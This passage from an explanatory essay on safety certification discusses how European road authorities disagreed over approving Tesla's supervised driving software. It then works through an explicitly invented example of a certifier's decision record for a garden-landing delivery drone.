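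3 ÷ 24 million = 1 per 8 million kilometres.

Fatal crashes are much rarer. If ordinary cars have one every 200 million kilometres (a rough figure for illustration), Tesla's cars would have to drive 600 million kilometres without one to show that they are no worse, which is 25 times as far as they had driven. RDW's approval came with a monitor that watches the driver and a duty to report, which RDW has for now increased from once a year to once a month.

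### Different verdicts on the same system

Drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit it detected by up to 50 per cent, though not on every road. On a road with a limit of 80 kilometres per hour, that would allow 120. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it would be

1.5² = 2.25

times as long.

Denmark's road authority knew about this setting and still accepted the system provisionally, because the driver always remains responsible, according to *Færdselsstyrelsen efter svensk Tesla-skepsis* (B.T., 2026). *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed the setting. Both authorities knew about the setting but disagreed about how far a certifier may rely on the driver's legal responsibility, and more disclosure or testing could not settle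 that disagreement.

Traficom, Finland's authority, asked whether drivers can exercise that responsibility in practice. It calls their monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management". Tesla's manual warns that the car may make sudden, unexpected manoeuvres, so drivers have to anticipate errors before the system gives any warning. They must then move their hands to a wheel that may already be turning. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 28 metres for every second this takes. Relying on drivers in this way assumes that they will react in time. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots, and an authority should test this one with ordinary drivers.

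Traficom also asked about high speeds, bends and hills, because a system based on deep learning may perform poorly in situations it was not trained for. The system overtakes on two-way roads, although according to its manual it does not work optimally on sharp curves.

In November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. They included a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, and a cut in the permitted speed margin from 50 to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a road with a limit of 80 kilometres per hour, the car could now reach 88. A week later Finland recognised the Dutch approval (EconoTimes, 2026, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*).

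By late November, 12 of the 27 member states backed the system, according to Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ* (2026). EU-wide approval needs at least 15 states that together have 65 per cent of the population. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that the committee may vote on 15 December.

### The certifier's own limits

An authority may lack the staff to judge a safety case. The UN draft set competence requirements for authorities, and Switzerland asked whether these also apply to an authority that receives an approval from another country. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country could therefore admit an automated vehicle without employing anyone able to assess it. Small authorities can sensibly rely on larger ones, but an error in the first examination then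 spreads to every country that accepts the result. Traficom addressed this risk by going through the approval documents with both Tesla and RDW before it decided.

Even a large authority like RDW has to reserve an examination like Tesla's for unusual cases, because it issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for whole vehicles and components.

Authorities also depend on the applicant's engineers and data. RDW describes its work with Tesla as a "joint intensive testing programme". A thousand test runs can reveal common failures, but RDW needed Tesla's much larger set of driving data to learn about rarer ones. RDW checked how Tesla collected and analysed that data, which was a good safeguard. A certifier should also state which of its conclusions depend on the applicant's data alone.

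Applicants can press for a quick decision, as Tesla did by repeatedly announcing dates in public. In November 2025 RDW confirmed that Tesla was expected to show in February that the system met the requirements, but said it did not yet know whether this schedule would hold. RDW granted the approval in April, so the announcements evidently did not force it to decide on schedule.

Authorities also face less visible financial pressure, because manufacturers pay for approvals and can choose which EU country's authority to apply to. A strict authority may therefore lose business. There is no public evidence that this affected RDW's decision. Concern about such ties grew after 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. European authorities had approved those cars, and American researchers exposed the difference between test and road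 emissions by measuring emissions on the road. In 2016 the European Commission proposed ending direct payments from manufacturers to test laboratories, although the scandal does not prove that fees influenced an approval. A 2018 law lets the Commission test vehicles itself, assess the work of national authorities and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

Confidentiality makes all of this harder for outsiders to check. Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sent RDW its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). ETSC's later *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* told ministers that no public evidence supported RDW's safety claim. It also cited two US investigations of the American version, although RDW says that the American and European versions are not comparable. ETSC has long opposed hands-off systems of this kind, but its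 request for evidence is still reasonable. RDW could publish its measures and overall results without revealing how Tesla's software works.

The EU vote affects more than one product. If the committee authorises the exemption, the Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. All manufacturers could then use the technology. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that the committee meets behind closed doors and gives outsiders no formal chance to ask questions. *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the committee set aside 25 minutes for the subject at its October meeting.

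For automated driving, UN working groups are trying to reduce differences between authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to expect. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in October the European Commission proposed further amendments, including more uniform audits of safety management systems. This should help when authorities disagree about evidence, but it will help less when they disagree about what is acceptable, as Sweden and Denmark did about speeding.

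### What the decision record should contain

A certifier should write its decision so that an assessor who joins years later can see how much the authority knew. A list of the evidence it examined is not enough, because readers will assume that nothing important was missing. The record should cover:

- what the assessors saw, with the version and digital fingerprint of each item, and whether they produced the evidence themselves or received it from the applicant;
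- what they asked for and did not see, with the reason;
- what they saw but did not understand, and why the system is acceptable anyway;
- the conditions of approval, and the events that end it;
- any disagreement among the assessors.

The entry on what nobody understood needs the most care. It should name the specific gap, such as "We do not know why the network misses people under blankets", so that a later assessor knows which accident reports to look for. "The network's operation is not fully transparent" is too vague, because it would be true of almost any network. The certifier can publish a version without the trade secrets, but should keep the gaps and conditions.

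### The decision on the example drone

The maker has applied to let its drone land in private gardens without supervision. Two problems remain, and all the numbers are again invented.

In the calm-air battery tests, the longest flight to the pad used 18 per cent. The drone flies at 15 metres per second, so a headwind of 8 would slow it to 7, and the same flight would use about

18 × 15 ÷ 7 ≈ 39 per cent.

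A drone that diverts with 25 per cent left would not arrive, so the certifier asks for more evidence. The maker raises the limit to 50 per cent and makes 60 new flights in wind of almost 8 metres per second. None of the flights uses more than 41 per cent. The assessors rerun the proof of the landing rules and accept the change.

The other problem is the network. The safety target is at most one landing per 1,000 occupied sites, but if misses depend on the person, the 3,000 attempts support only a miss rate below 1 per cent. The infrared camera stopped nine of the ten landings it had to catch, but with so few cases its true success rate could be as low as 60 per cent. The drone might therefore land on

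1% × 0.4 = 0.4%

of the people, four times the limit. If misses depend on the garden, the result could be worse still.

The maker proposes that a remote operator check the live picture before each descent. If nobody confirms within the 30 seconds of holding that the site is clear, the drone diverts. Operators who almost always see empty gardens may stop looking carefully, so the maker mixes 3,000 photographs of occupied gardens into their normal work, each showing a different person and place. Airport security staff face similar tests with images of fictitious weapons. The operators reject all 3,000, which supports a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 even if the network detects nobody.

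The certifier records this decision:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | We approve garden deliveries for one year if an operator confirms every landing. We refuse landings without an operator. |
| Seen | The rules and their proof, the flight controller's tests, the network's weights, its training records and all test logs. The fingerprints match the drone. The maker ran the landing, battery and operator tests, and we checked the logs. |
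| Not seen | Tests with the sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon, or landing attempts in more than 20 gardens. The maker has not done them. |
| Not understood | We do not know which features the network uses to recognise people, because the heat maps failed their check. We do not know why it missed a dummy under a blanket. We accept this because the operators meet the limit without the network. |
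| Our own understanding | After more practice, each of the three assessors correctly predicted what the drone would do in 30 new hazardous scenarios. |
| Conditions | The sun is at least 10 degrees above the horizon. Staff keep the pad fenced and clear, because the drone has no rule for an occupied pad. The operator watches the whole descent and can stop it. The maker keeps inserting test photographs, retrains the network only under the agreed change plan, and reports every month how often people are on the site. |
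| Approval lapses if | The software changes outside the plan, operators miss two of any 3,000 test photographs, more than 1 in 5,000 sites are occupied, or a drone starts to land above a person. |

The maker may apply to remove the operator after 3,000 landing attempts without a miss. Each attempt must involve a different person in a different garden, and enough of these people must be lying down to support the same limit for people in that position.
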